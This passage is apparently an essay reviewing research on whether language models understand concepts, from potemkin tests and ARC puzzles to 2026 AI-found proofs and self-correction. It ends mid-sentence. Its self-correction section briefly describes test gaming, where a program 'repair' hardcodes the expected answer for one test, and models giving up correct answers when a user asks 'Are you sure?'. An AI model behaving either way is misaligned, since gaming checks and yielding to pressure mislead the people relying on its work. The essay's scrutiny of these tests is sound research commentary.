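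Judges in the imitation game also tended to be right when they picked a player as the human because that player didn't know something. A model with no gaps in its knowledge therefore has to hide what it knows, and it may lose the game by answering a question about metre correctly. Turing's examiner had no second player to compare the machine with and never asked whether it was human, so he could give it credit for correct answers.

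## Explaining a concept and using it

A pupil who can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables usually understands what a haiku is. Her teacher may still ask her to write one. If the last line has nine syllables, the teacher will suspect that she has learned only the definition.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested language models with the same two steps. GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then chose words that didn't rhyme when it had to write in that scheme. When the researchers asked about the result, it correctly said that the words didn't rhyme. They call such a mistake a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. In their view, no person would give this combination of right and wrong answers.

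### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

Their argument starts from the question of why short exams work at all. For a given concept, let X be the set of all pieces of text that bear on it, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1}

which assigns 1 to the texts it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. Nobody can check a pupil's interpretation on every text in X, but teachers don't need to, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get all her haikus wrong in the same way.

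Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a smallest set of questions such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Suppose people only ever have three ideas of a haiku: the correct one, a version with eight syllables in the middle line, and any three-line poem. An examiner can then ask a pupil whether a poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. Both mistaken ideas lead to "yes", so anyone who says "no" has understood, which makes this question a keystone. But a model might reject that poem and accept one of five, six and five syllables, a pair of answers that fits none of the three ideas. The model would then pass the exam despite misunderstanding haiku in a way the examiner never had to test for in people.

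Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that an exam designed for people is valid for models if models can have the same interpretations as people. This condition is slightly stronger than the argument needs, since it would be enough if models could misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can. If models can also misunderstand it in other ways, a good exam score still predicts a good score on more questions of the same kind, but not success in using the concept elsewhere.

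The framework is useful because it states what we assume when we take a machine's passing the bar exam as evidence that it understands the law. But it doesn't account for slips. A poet who miscounts one line has departed from f\*, though we would still say she knows what a haiku is. The set F_h contains only settled misunderstandings. If it also contained every careless mistake, no short exam could show that a person understands a concept either. To show that a model's potemkins reflect real misunderstanding, researchers therefore have to rule out slips and hard questions as the cause of its errors.

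### Three ways to use a concept

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used definitions as keystones and graded the models' answers themselves. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, they then gave the model three kinds of task.

In the classification task, the model had to identify whether an example fit the concept. The literary examples included recent competition poems, and economics PhD students wrote the games. The examples of biases came from 40 posts on the Reddit forum "Am I Overreacting", which psychologists had labelled. In the generation task, the model wrote its own example under constraints, such as an analogy about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model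 changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rate is how often a model gets these tasks wrong after defining the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for both generation and editing. For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing between "yes" and "no", which is wrong half the time, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples.

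*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the numbers look bigger and makes them harder to interpret. That is fair for classification. But the post also halves the failure rates for generation and editing, from 40% to about 20%, which is a mistake because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only the classification figures.

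These averages hide large differences between subjects. For generation, the average failure rate across the seven models was about 71% in game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for psychological biases. The game theory tasks were often demanding. One required a table of payoffs for two players with three choices each, in which all the numbers were different and exactly a given number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. A person who understood Pareto optimality perfectly well would want to work this out on paper, and might still get it wrong.

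For psychological biases the pattern is reversed. The models usually wrote acceptable examples of the biases but misjudged about 35% of the Reddit questions. They may have been unable to recognise what they could describe and produce. It is at least as likely that the questions were hard, since it isn't easy to tell from one post whether a stranger is showing "naive cynicism" or has good reason to distrust his girlfriend. Three psychologists set each label by majority vote, so some labels may have passed by two votes to one.

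The result about definitions is more secure. Suppose the models understood half of the concepts and defined all of those correctly. To define 94.2% correctly overall, they must also have correctly defined about 88% of the concepts they didn't understand. The likelihood ratio of a correct definition would then be 1/0.88, or about 1.1, making it very weak evidence of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues also simulated longer exams, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and found that passing them made success on ten further classifications only modestly more likely.

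### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that uses a concept wrongly might have a mistaken but stable idea of it, like the pupil with the eight-syllable line, or no stable idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of the same 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own text and asked whether it was an example. Their incoherence score is the rate of disagreement, again doubled so that guessing scores 1.

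The paper gives the range as 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest score in its table is 0.03, for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o had the highest score, disagreeing with itself about 32% of the time. Among models trained to reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with themselves in about 2% of cases and o1-mini in 8%. Some models without this training also had low rates, including Gemini 2.0 at under 5%. In game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than chance.

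A low incoherence score doesn't show that a model has the concept right. A model with a fixed wrong idea of a haiku would score zero. DeepSeek-R1's answers were almost always consistent with each other, but it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

The researchers then built an automatic procedure using questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered a question correctly, it wrote and answered five more on the same concept, then graded its answers in a new conversation. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had each model write a subtly wrong version of each answer and grade that. About 31% of the time, the models rejected an original answer or approved an altered one. Doubling that figure gives a potemkin rate of 0.62.

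Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound. A model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake, either in answering, if the answer was wrong, or in grading, if it was right. In one case, Claude asked how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but then marked this answer wrong. However, if a model gives a wrong answer and approves it, it has made two mistakes and the procedure counts neither.

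It can also include disagreements that have little to do with the concept. A model may write an ambiguous question, for which either verdict is reasonable, or make an arithmetic error. When grading, the model was told to accept only answers whose reasoning was completely correct, which encourages fault-finding. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found the same tendency in newer models. They took definitions from an international standard and falsified copies by swapping words or deleting a phrase, such as "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. Most models, including GPT-5.2, were good at spotting the false definitions but rejected many genuine ones, sometimes with invented reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception and tended to be too lenient.

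Strict grading might help explain why the reasoning models, though more coherent than the others, didn't have lower potemkin rates on the automatic procedure, an oddity noted in the LessWrong post. The rate was 0.66 for o3-mini and 0.46 for GPT-4o. Nobody has shown that strictness is the reason, but the more coherent model's worse score needs some explanation before anyone treats the rate as a measure of misunderstanding.

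### The missing human scores

The potemkin study meets most of the conditions for a fair test. It names its models and concepts, its marking doesn't depend on whether a brain or a chip produced the answers, and a model could have scored zero. It fails on the comparison with people, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to a human control group. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, they present examples of errors that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. Since they selected the examples for that purpose, these show that some of the errors are strange but not how many.

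How much each error counts against the model depends on the missing scores. If people who understand the concepts misclassify 5% of the examples, a system that misclassifies 27.5% is 5.5 times as likely as they are to get an example wrong, and each error would be serious evidence against the model. If those people misclassify 25%, the system is only 1.1 times as likely to get one wrong, and an error would be almost worthless as evidence.

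The claim about definitions also needs human data. The LessWrong post objects that students do memorise definitions they can't apply, and most teachers would agree. Conversely, people can often give examples of a concept they can't define. The post nevertheless suggests that people's error rates probably wouldn't reach 20% or 30%. That guess seems reasonable for slant rhymes but less so for payoff tables. Testing forty students would take an afternoon and would be better than guessing.

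*Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of whether models can produce a word when given its definition, also has no human participants. It calls a human test with the same materials "the decisive missing control".

### Five uses of one rule

The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and definitions of the 32 concepts they used are widely available online. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested newer models on rules that a solver has to work out from examples. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, every row of a small grid contains one grey square, whose position determines the colour of the whole row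 in the second grid.

Beger and colleagues added five further uses of the same rule. The model had to:

- write a computer program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it, with all five judgements correct;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one.

They ran five models twice on 400 public puzzles and then on 50 puzzles they had made themselves:

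| Model | Standard task, public puzzles | All five uses, public puzzles | All five if results were independent | All five uses, new puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 1% |

The fall from the standard task to all five uses looks dramatic, but some of it is just arithmetic. A solver who passes each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time will pass all five only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore calculated an independence baseline, the score a model would get if success at one use made success at the others no more likely. For GPT-5.4 it is

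0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 ≈ 0.34

GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 47% of the puzzles, and every model beat its baseline. This would be expected if some puzzles are easier than others for every use. So the low scores in the third column don't by themselves show that the models grasp a rule for one purpose but not for another.

A better check compares five different uses with five attempts at the same use. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. Trying each of the five uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying a single use five times. When they left out the invention of new pairs, where results varied most between attempts, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. GPT-5.4 seems to have been unreliable in general on these puzzles, and trying different uses exposed failures only slightly more often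 than repeating one. Its two runs on the 400 public puzzles suggest the same general unreliability. It passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 puzzles in both.

Beger and colleagues also compared each model's program with its other answers, using only cases in which the program solved the puzzle's own examples and its standard test. On the public puzzles, the program agreed with another answer 99.1% of the time when that answer was right, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. On the new puzzles, it agreed with wrong answers only 17.1% of the time. They conclude that models often give answers that contradict a rule they have correctly stated.

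This conclusion is correct, but the contrast between 99.1% and 21.1% is less surprising than it looks, because a perfectly correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer. The 21.1% comes from programs that passed the initial checks but still had a fault, which the model repeated elsewhere. How often a model with a working program gave a wrong answer is more informative. The counts in the paper imply that models that could write the rule as working code still broke it in about 9% of answers on the public puzzles and 24% on the new ones. That gap is real, but much smaller than the 1–8% in the last column of the table suggests.

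Each use took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't see the program it had written and had to infer the rule again from the examples. The nearest human equivalent would be someone who solves a puzzle, forgets the solution overnight and misreads the puzzle the next morning. That person's answers would contradict each other, but not because the person broke a rule while looking at it.

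Because the tests were expensive, Beger and colleagues mostly used low reasoning settings, which limit how much working a model writes before it answers. Claude Opus 4.6 passed all five uses on 21.8% of the public puzzles when it wrote no working, compared with 37.6% in the main test. More working might raise the scores further, but developers had probably trained some of the models on the public puzzles, which would make scores on those puzzles too high.

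The human evidence is thin here too. Two or three members of the team tried most of the new puzzles, and the team kept a puzzle if at least one person found the right grid. They didn't record how long it took, and nobody attempted all five uses. Some questions may have more than one defensible answer, since a few examples rarely fix a rule completely. The models did worst at rejecting wrong grids that people had made, accepting between 47% and 71% of them on the new puzzles. Some of these grids may count as wrong only because the person followed a slightly different rule from the one the puzzle's author had in mind. It would be useful to know how often the people who made those grids would accept one another's.

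### When the same model is author and judge

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the idea of comparing a model with itself to ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 491 concepts from exams, medicine and finance. They devised 12 tests in which a model produces something with a stated property and then judges, in a new conversation, whether the result has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then has to solve it. In another, it gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to recognise that the reasoning is incomplete.

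Agreement depended heavily on the test. Models accepted their own examples of a concept 94% of the time but recognised their own incomplete reasoning only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated a sample of the tests five times each, the tests gave their most common outcome 92% of the time, so chance explains little of this variation.

Some of the disagreement nevertheless seems to reflect how strictly a model judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved only 39% of its own lists of an example's true attributes, but it caught every list in which it had deliberately put a false one. A model that tends to find fault could produce this pattern whether or not it understood the concepts. Conversely, a model that agreed with everything would look perfectly consistent, because the consistent answer is "yes" in all ten of the yes-or-no tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig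 acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

The researchers also tested whether more consistent models are more reliable. They used clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in medical conversations, such as failing to ask enough about a patient's fainting episode. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for medical exam scores. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. The link across models is uncertain because there were so few of them, and it became much weaker when the researchers left out the test of incomplete reasoning. A tendency to approve whatever it is shown could make a model both look consistent and overlook what is missing, though the study doesn't establish this.

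Agreement is therefore poor evidence of understanding on its own. Disagreement is more useful because two opposite answers to a clear question can't both be right. An outside check is still needed to find out whether the author or the judge made the mistake.

### Knowledge and application in newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for the gap between explaining a concept and using it, but do not use the potemkin framework. *CORE* (2025) reverses the order of the test, starting with use. After a model failed a mathematics exercise, the researchers asked it to describe the concept the exercise required, such as linear independence. In most cases, the model described it correctly and fully.

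*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, holds the required knowledge fixed and varies how much a model has to do with it. Failures to apply knowledge made up 37% of three Korean models' errors at the lowest of three levels and 77% at the highest. Even when given the relevant facts, the eight models in the full test scored between 63% and 94% at the highest level. Adding statements about how to apply the facts raised every score by a further 3 to 15 percentage points. Because the researchers supplied the facts first and these statements second, the results are better evidence that applying knowledge is a separate skill than a comparison between an easy definition and a hard task would be.

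A model can describe an expression but fail a related task for reasons other than a lack of understanding. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) reports that models failed to restore the original form of 24% to 54% of the new Chinese expressions they could describe. This task tests knowledge of a word's origin, which people don't need in order to use the word correctly. Many divers, for example, know what scuba gear is but can't say what the letters of "scuba" stand for.

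In some subjects, the gap between explaining a concept and using it has narrowed a great deal. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) sorts models' errors on problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The weaker models mostly failed by applying the wrong physics. The stronger ones rarely did, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Solving these hard problems requires using concepts, not just defining them, so it is difficult to maintain that current models can only recite. The remaining mistakes included calculating incorrectly, answering a different question, and giving a familiar textbook result instead of the one the problem called for.

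Models also fall back on textbook knowledge in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which changes a law of physics and asks models to work out the consequences. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made five attempts each, and none of the 15 attempts passed every part. Typically, a model named the altered law correctly but then calculated the numerical answer with a formula from ordinary physics.

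## Unfamiliar and altered problems

When a problem alters a law of physics, a model may still use the memorized formula. An examiner can test for the same error in other subjects by changing a familiar problem so that the memorized answer is wrong but the principle behind the problem still gives the right one.

Arithmetic in base 9 is an example. The digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 47 and 35, a pupil adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine with three left over, so she writes 3 and carries 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 83. Anyone who falls back on ordinary arithmetic will write 82. That mistake is more revealing than 74, which could come from any slip.

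Different alterations to a problem rule out different explanations for a correct answer. New names and numbers make a memorised answer useless, but a memorised method will still work. A new rule, such as doing the arithmetic in base 9, makes the usual method fail too. If the question includes an irrelevant number, a solver who uses every number will get it wrong. If nobody has solved a problem, there is no answer to memorise, although all the methods it needs may be in textbooks.

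### New numbers, new rules and small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned 100 school maths questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though GPT-4o's score hardly fell. Adding irrelevant facts lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones.

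Subtracting the kiwis is a silly mistake, but some pupils would probably make it too, because school questions rarely include a number for no reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test any pupils, so we can't tell how the models compare with them.

A year earlier, in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 tasks, including addition. GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse under the changed rules, though mostly still better than chance. The researchers separately checked whether each model had grasped the new rules. GPT-4 usually had, so misreading the instructions doesn't fully explain its lower scores.

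But people would also do worse in base 9, because they have practised in base 10 since childhood. A lower score shows that a skill depends on practice, as do many skills that people understand. If the wrong answers were mostly the ones that base 10 gives, that would be better evidence against understanding.

These models are now old, and current ones would probably find base-9 sums easy. The altered physics problems were a harder test of the same kind, and recent models still made mistakes on them. Newer models also did far worse on PotARCin's new puzzles than on its public ones, although the new puzzles may have been harder.

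### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which made puzzles longer instead of changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

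Models trained to reason at length solved small puzzles but none beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzles in the prompt didn't prevent the failure. Many readers concluded that the models had only been imitating reasoning.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move, and that the longest solutions didn't fit within their output limits. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, the models wrote one. In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the researchers had marked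 models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

Lawsen is clearly right about the impossible puzzles, but his point about output limits explains only some of the other failures. If a move takes about ten tokens, a fifteen-disc solution needs about 330,000 tokens, far more than the roughly 64,000 available. But a ten-disc solution needs only about 10,000, and the models failed at ten discs too. They also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

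His replacement test has a different problem. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi appear in many programming textbooks, so a model that had memorised one would pass.

Carelessness could also produce a collapse. Suppose a solver knows the procedure and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. The chance of a perfect solution is then

0.999¹²⁷ ≈ 88% for seven discs

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36% for ten discs

and practically zero for fifteen. The solver understands the puzzle equally well at every size. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less working on harder puzzles, but it does mean that a long puzzle partly tests stamina. Before anyone counts a failure against a model's understanding, they should check that the puzzle has a solution, that the answer fits, and that a person who understood the puzzle would have got it right.

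### Easy questions with a trap

Short questions avoid the problem of stamina. In *BrainBench* (2026), Tang collected 100 questions that he considered trivially easy for people, in 20 categories of five. One is whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency just across the street. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to get there, but the short distance suggests walking.

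Tang asked each model every question several times. He measured accuracy, the share of all answers that were right, and consistency, the share of questions that a model got right every time. His text describes ten runs per question, but the published totals are out of 300, which fits three. The last column below shows how consistent each model would have been over three runs if it had found all the questions equally hard:

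| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistency if all questions were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 80.3% | 74% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% | 45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, extended thinking | 74.0% | 64% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24% | 6% |

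As the last column shows, every model was far more consistent than it would have been if its mistakes had fallen at random, so each one mostly got the same questions right and the same questions wrong. This is evidence against Tang's view that the gap between accuracy and consistency is a sign of erratic reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most erratic of the better models. It was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 with extended thinking, but there were fewer questions that it got right every time.

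Repeated mistakes are better evidence of a shortcut than occasional ones. GPT-4o got none of the questions like the rental car one right, although guessing at random between walking and driving would get about half right. It seems to have followed a rule such as "if it's near, walk". Newer models follow that rule less often, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 73% of these questions right. But even the best model in the table got at least seven of the 100 questions wrong every time, as its totals imply.

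Some of those questions may be flawed. Tang didn't give them to people, and there are three that no model ever answered correctly. Another question asks whether someone whose boat needs repairs should walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. Tang's answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. But a sensible owner might walk over first to ask whether the dock had space, especially if the boat had a hole in its hull.

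Extended thinking, which lets a model write out more reasoning before it answers, raised overall accuracy by about three percentage points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it seemed to hurt in some categories. GPT-5.4's score fell by 26.7 points on everyday physics and by 13.3 on questions with several negatives, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word, such as "exactly" or "at least". Tang suggests that the extra reasoning led the models to abandon correct first answers.

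That may happen, but these figures are weak evidence for it. If there were three runs, each category had only 15 answers per model, so a fall of 26.7 points means four more wrong answers and a fall of 20 means three. Across 20 categories and two models, a few such falls would be likely by chance. On the questions about scope, extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's score by 13.3 points.

### Problems nobody had solved

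A critic can always suspect that an altered puzzle resembles something in the training data. It is harder to suspect this of an open problem in mathematics, because experts have looked for a solution and found none.

One such problem was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists three switches with a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its listed position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. With *n* switches there are 2ⁿ settings, about a thousand for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a few hundred. Researchers found methods faster than trying every setting, but their running time still grew as 2^(cn) for some fixed number c above zero. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo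 and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no method could do better than this.

In October 2026 OpenAI's AI proved them wrong. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the new algorithm's running time is governed by

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is fixed. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough n the algorithm beats 2^(cn) however small c is. An internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

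This is about as far from retrieval as a test can get. No proof existed to copy, and a model that repeated the usual view would have defended the hypothesis, since the literature favored it and researchers had spent decades deriving results that would hold if it were true.

Both companies checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so the AI can't have succeeded just by persuading a gullible judge. Lean doesn't check whether the statement proved is the one people care about, so Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the statement in OpenAI's version and found it correct. He also calculated that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. It therefore has no practical use, but that doesn't make the proof any easier to find.

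A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Anthropic reported that an earlier attempt by an unreleased Claude model had failed, although it raised the proven share of the relevant zeros of the zeta function that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because a mathematician and a model found the proof together, it is weaker evidence about Claude alone than the 3-SAT algorithm is.

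These two results are part of a larger trend. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Outside mathematics, the news agency AFP reported in October 2026 that an engineer, Carter Church, had used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Nobody had solved the cipher before, so the model can't have memorised the solution.

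Together these results rule out retrieval as a general explanation of what the best models do. They don't show that the same models would avoid the rental-car trap, since BrainBench tested older models. They also don't show that success on hard problems requires everything people mean by understanding.

### Search without grasp

Critics now have a better explanation than memorised answers for a language model's success. Perhaps the model proposes steps, a checker rejects the bad ones, and a proof eventually comes out, although nothing in the process understands why the theorem is true. Similarly, the Bombe, a machine that codebreakers used in the Second World War to test settings of the German Enigma cipher, found the right settings without understanding German.

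The proofs can't literally be brute force, although *Mathocalypse* (Stewartson, 2026) calls them that and attributes them to swarms of chatbots trying endless combinations of existing mathematics. If a proof has 100 steps and only ten options at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, yet Claude found the 3-SAT algorithm within 14 million tokens. OpenAI also didn't need swarms for most of its results. It released work on 372 open problems on 6 October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens.

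A checker like Lean can shorten the search by rejecting invalid steps, but it can't identify which valid steps lead toward a proof, and most don't. The model does much of the work of choosing promising steps. The Bombe didn't have to make such choices because people had narrowed its search in advance.

Another complaint is that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which might take only luck. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%, and djbinder found that they made up a smaller share of AI results than of human ones. The mathematician Bill Gasarch (2026), in *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, adds that counterexamples may not really be a separate kind of result, since even the disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős required an infinite family of them. He also responds to the complaint that AI only uses known mathematics, saying that probably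 99% of all theorems do the same.

How the models use known mathematics is evidence about whether they understand it. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He recounts in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that this trick appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model did take the idea from Sauer, but a student who saw that her teacher's trick would solve two unrelated problems, neither of which the teacher had solved, would get credit for understanding it.

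The success rate also gives the critic little support. OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, as Fortnow notes in *Open No More* (2026). These were open problems, so its score should be compared with that of mathematicians, who had solved none of them, rather than with a score on school exercises.

The critic's best evidence is how hard the proofs are to read, since people who understand a proof can usually give its main idea in a few minutes. Impagliazzo called the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

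In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student checking every step of a proof by Johan Håstad. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition instead, and Fortnow "had nothing". If he could follow every step of a proof without understanding it, a computer presumably can too.

However, Fortnow was checking somebody else's proof, and finding a proof is harder to do without some idea of why it should work. The AI proofs also seem to contain ideas that people can extract. Two researchers posted simpler versions of the 3-SAT result within days, and human experts have unpacked an AI proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports. A blind search might find a good idea by chance, but it is much less likely to do so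 hundreds of times.

So the results are strong evidence of a general ability to find what matters in a new problem. On an ability-based account, this ability is a large part of understanding mathematics. Someone with a model-based account will want to know what guides the choice of steps, and a finished proof isn't enough to determine that.

An examiner could learn more by removing one of the theorem's assumptions, turning off Lean, and asking the model which step of its proof now fails and whether any of it can be saved. A system that had relied on Lean to reject its bad guesses would have little basis for an answer, while one that understood why each assumption was there should answer quickly. For now, outsiders can't easily run this test, because both companies used internal models to find the 3-SAT algorithm, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs it released on 6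 October.

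## Self-correction as evidence

A pupil adding 47 and 35 in base 9 writes 82 out of habit, then rereads it and changes it to 83. To reject her first answer, she had to compare it with the rule for carrying in base 9. Someone who had memorised 83 would not have needed that rule, so a teacher can learn more from a corrected answer than from one that was right the first time. A language model that corrects its own error must likewise have applied a standard that its first answer did not meet.

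But answers also change for other reasons. The pupil may have seen her teacher frown, or she may have been guessing all along and guessed again.

### Four ways to meet an error

Models sometimes correct themselves partway through their working without being prompted. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for tracing mistakes through a model's written reasoning. One person used it to follow a long calculation that the model did digit by digit, and found that an early borrowing mistake kept producing an impossible digit, ten. Each time, the model went back and changed earlier digits. The only sign of a mistake was the ten itself, since a digit can't exceed nine.

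A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives a slight hint that the answer may be wrong, because people tend to ask this about answers they doubt. The user hasn't said where the error is, or even that there is one, so the model has to look for a mistake and also decide how much weight to give the user's doubt.

If the user points to the error, the model only has to repair it. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), Gladys Tyen and colleagues found in 2024 that models could repair an error once they had its location but couldn't find it themselves. Giving the location doesn't always help, though. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that location hints made all three models it tested perform worse.

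Feedback can also come from outside the conversation, for example when a program fails a test. Suppose a model writes a program to average a list of numbers that crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. A good repair handles empty lists in general, while a bad one adds a line that returns the expected answer for that one test. An examiner can tell them apart by running tests the model hasn't seen.

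Self-correction is intrinsic when nothing outside the model signals an error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains from outside feedback don't necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. When a program fails a test, for example, the failure has already revealed the mistake, although repairing the program may still take some grasp of how it works.

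### Telling correction from giving way

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. An examiner asks "Are you sure?" about every answer. Both models abandon 80% of their wrong answers, which looks like good self-correction. But one also abandons 70% of its right answers, while the other abandons only 10%. If every abandoned wrong answer turns into a right one, they finish with

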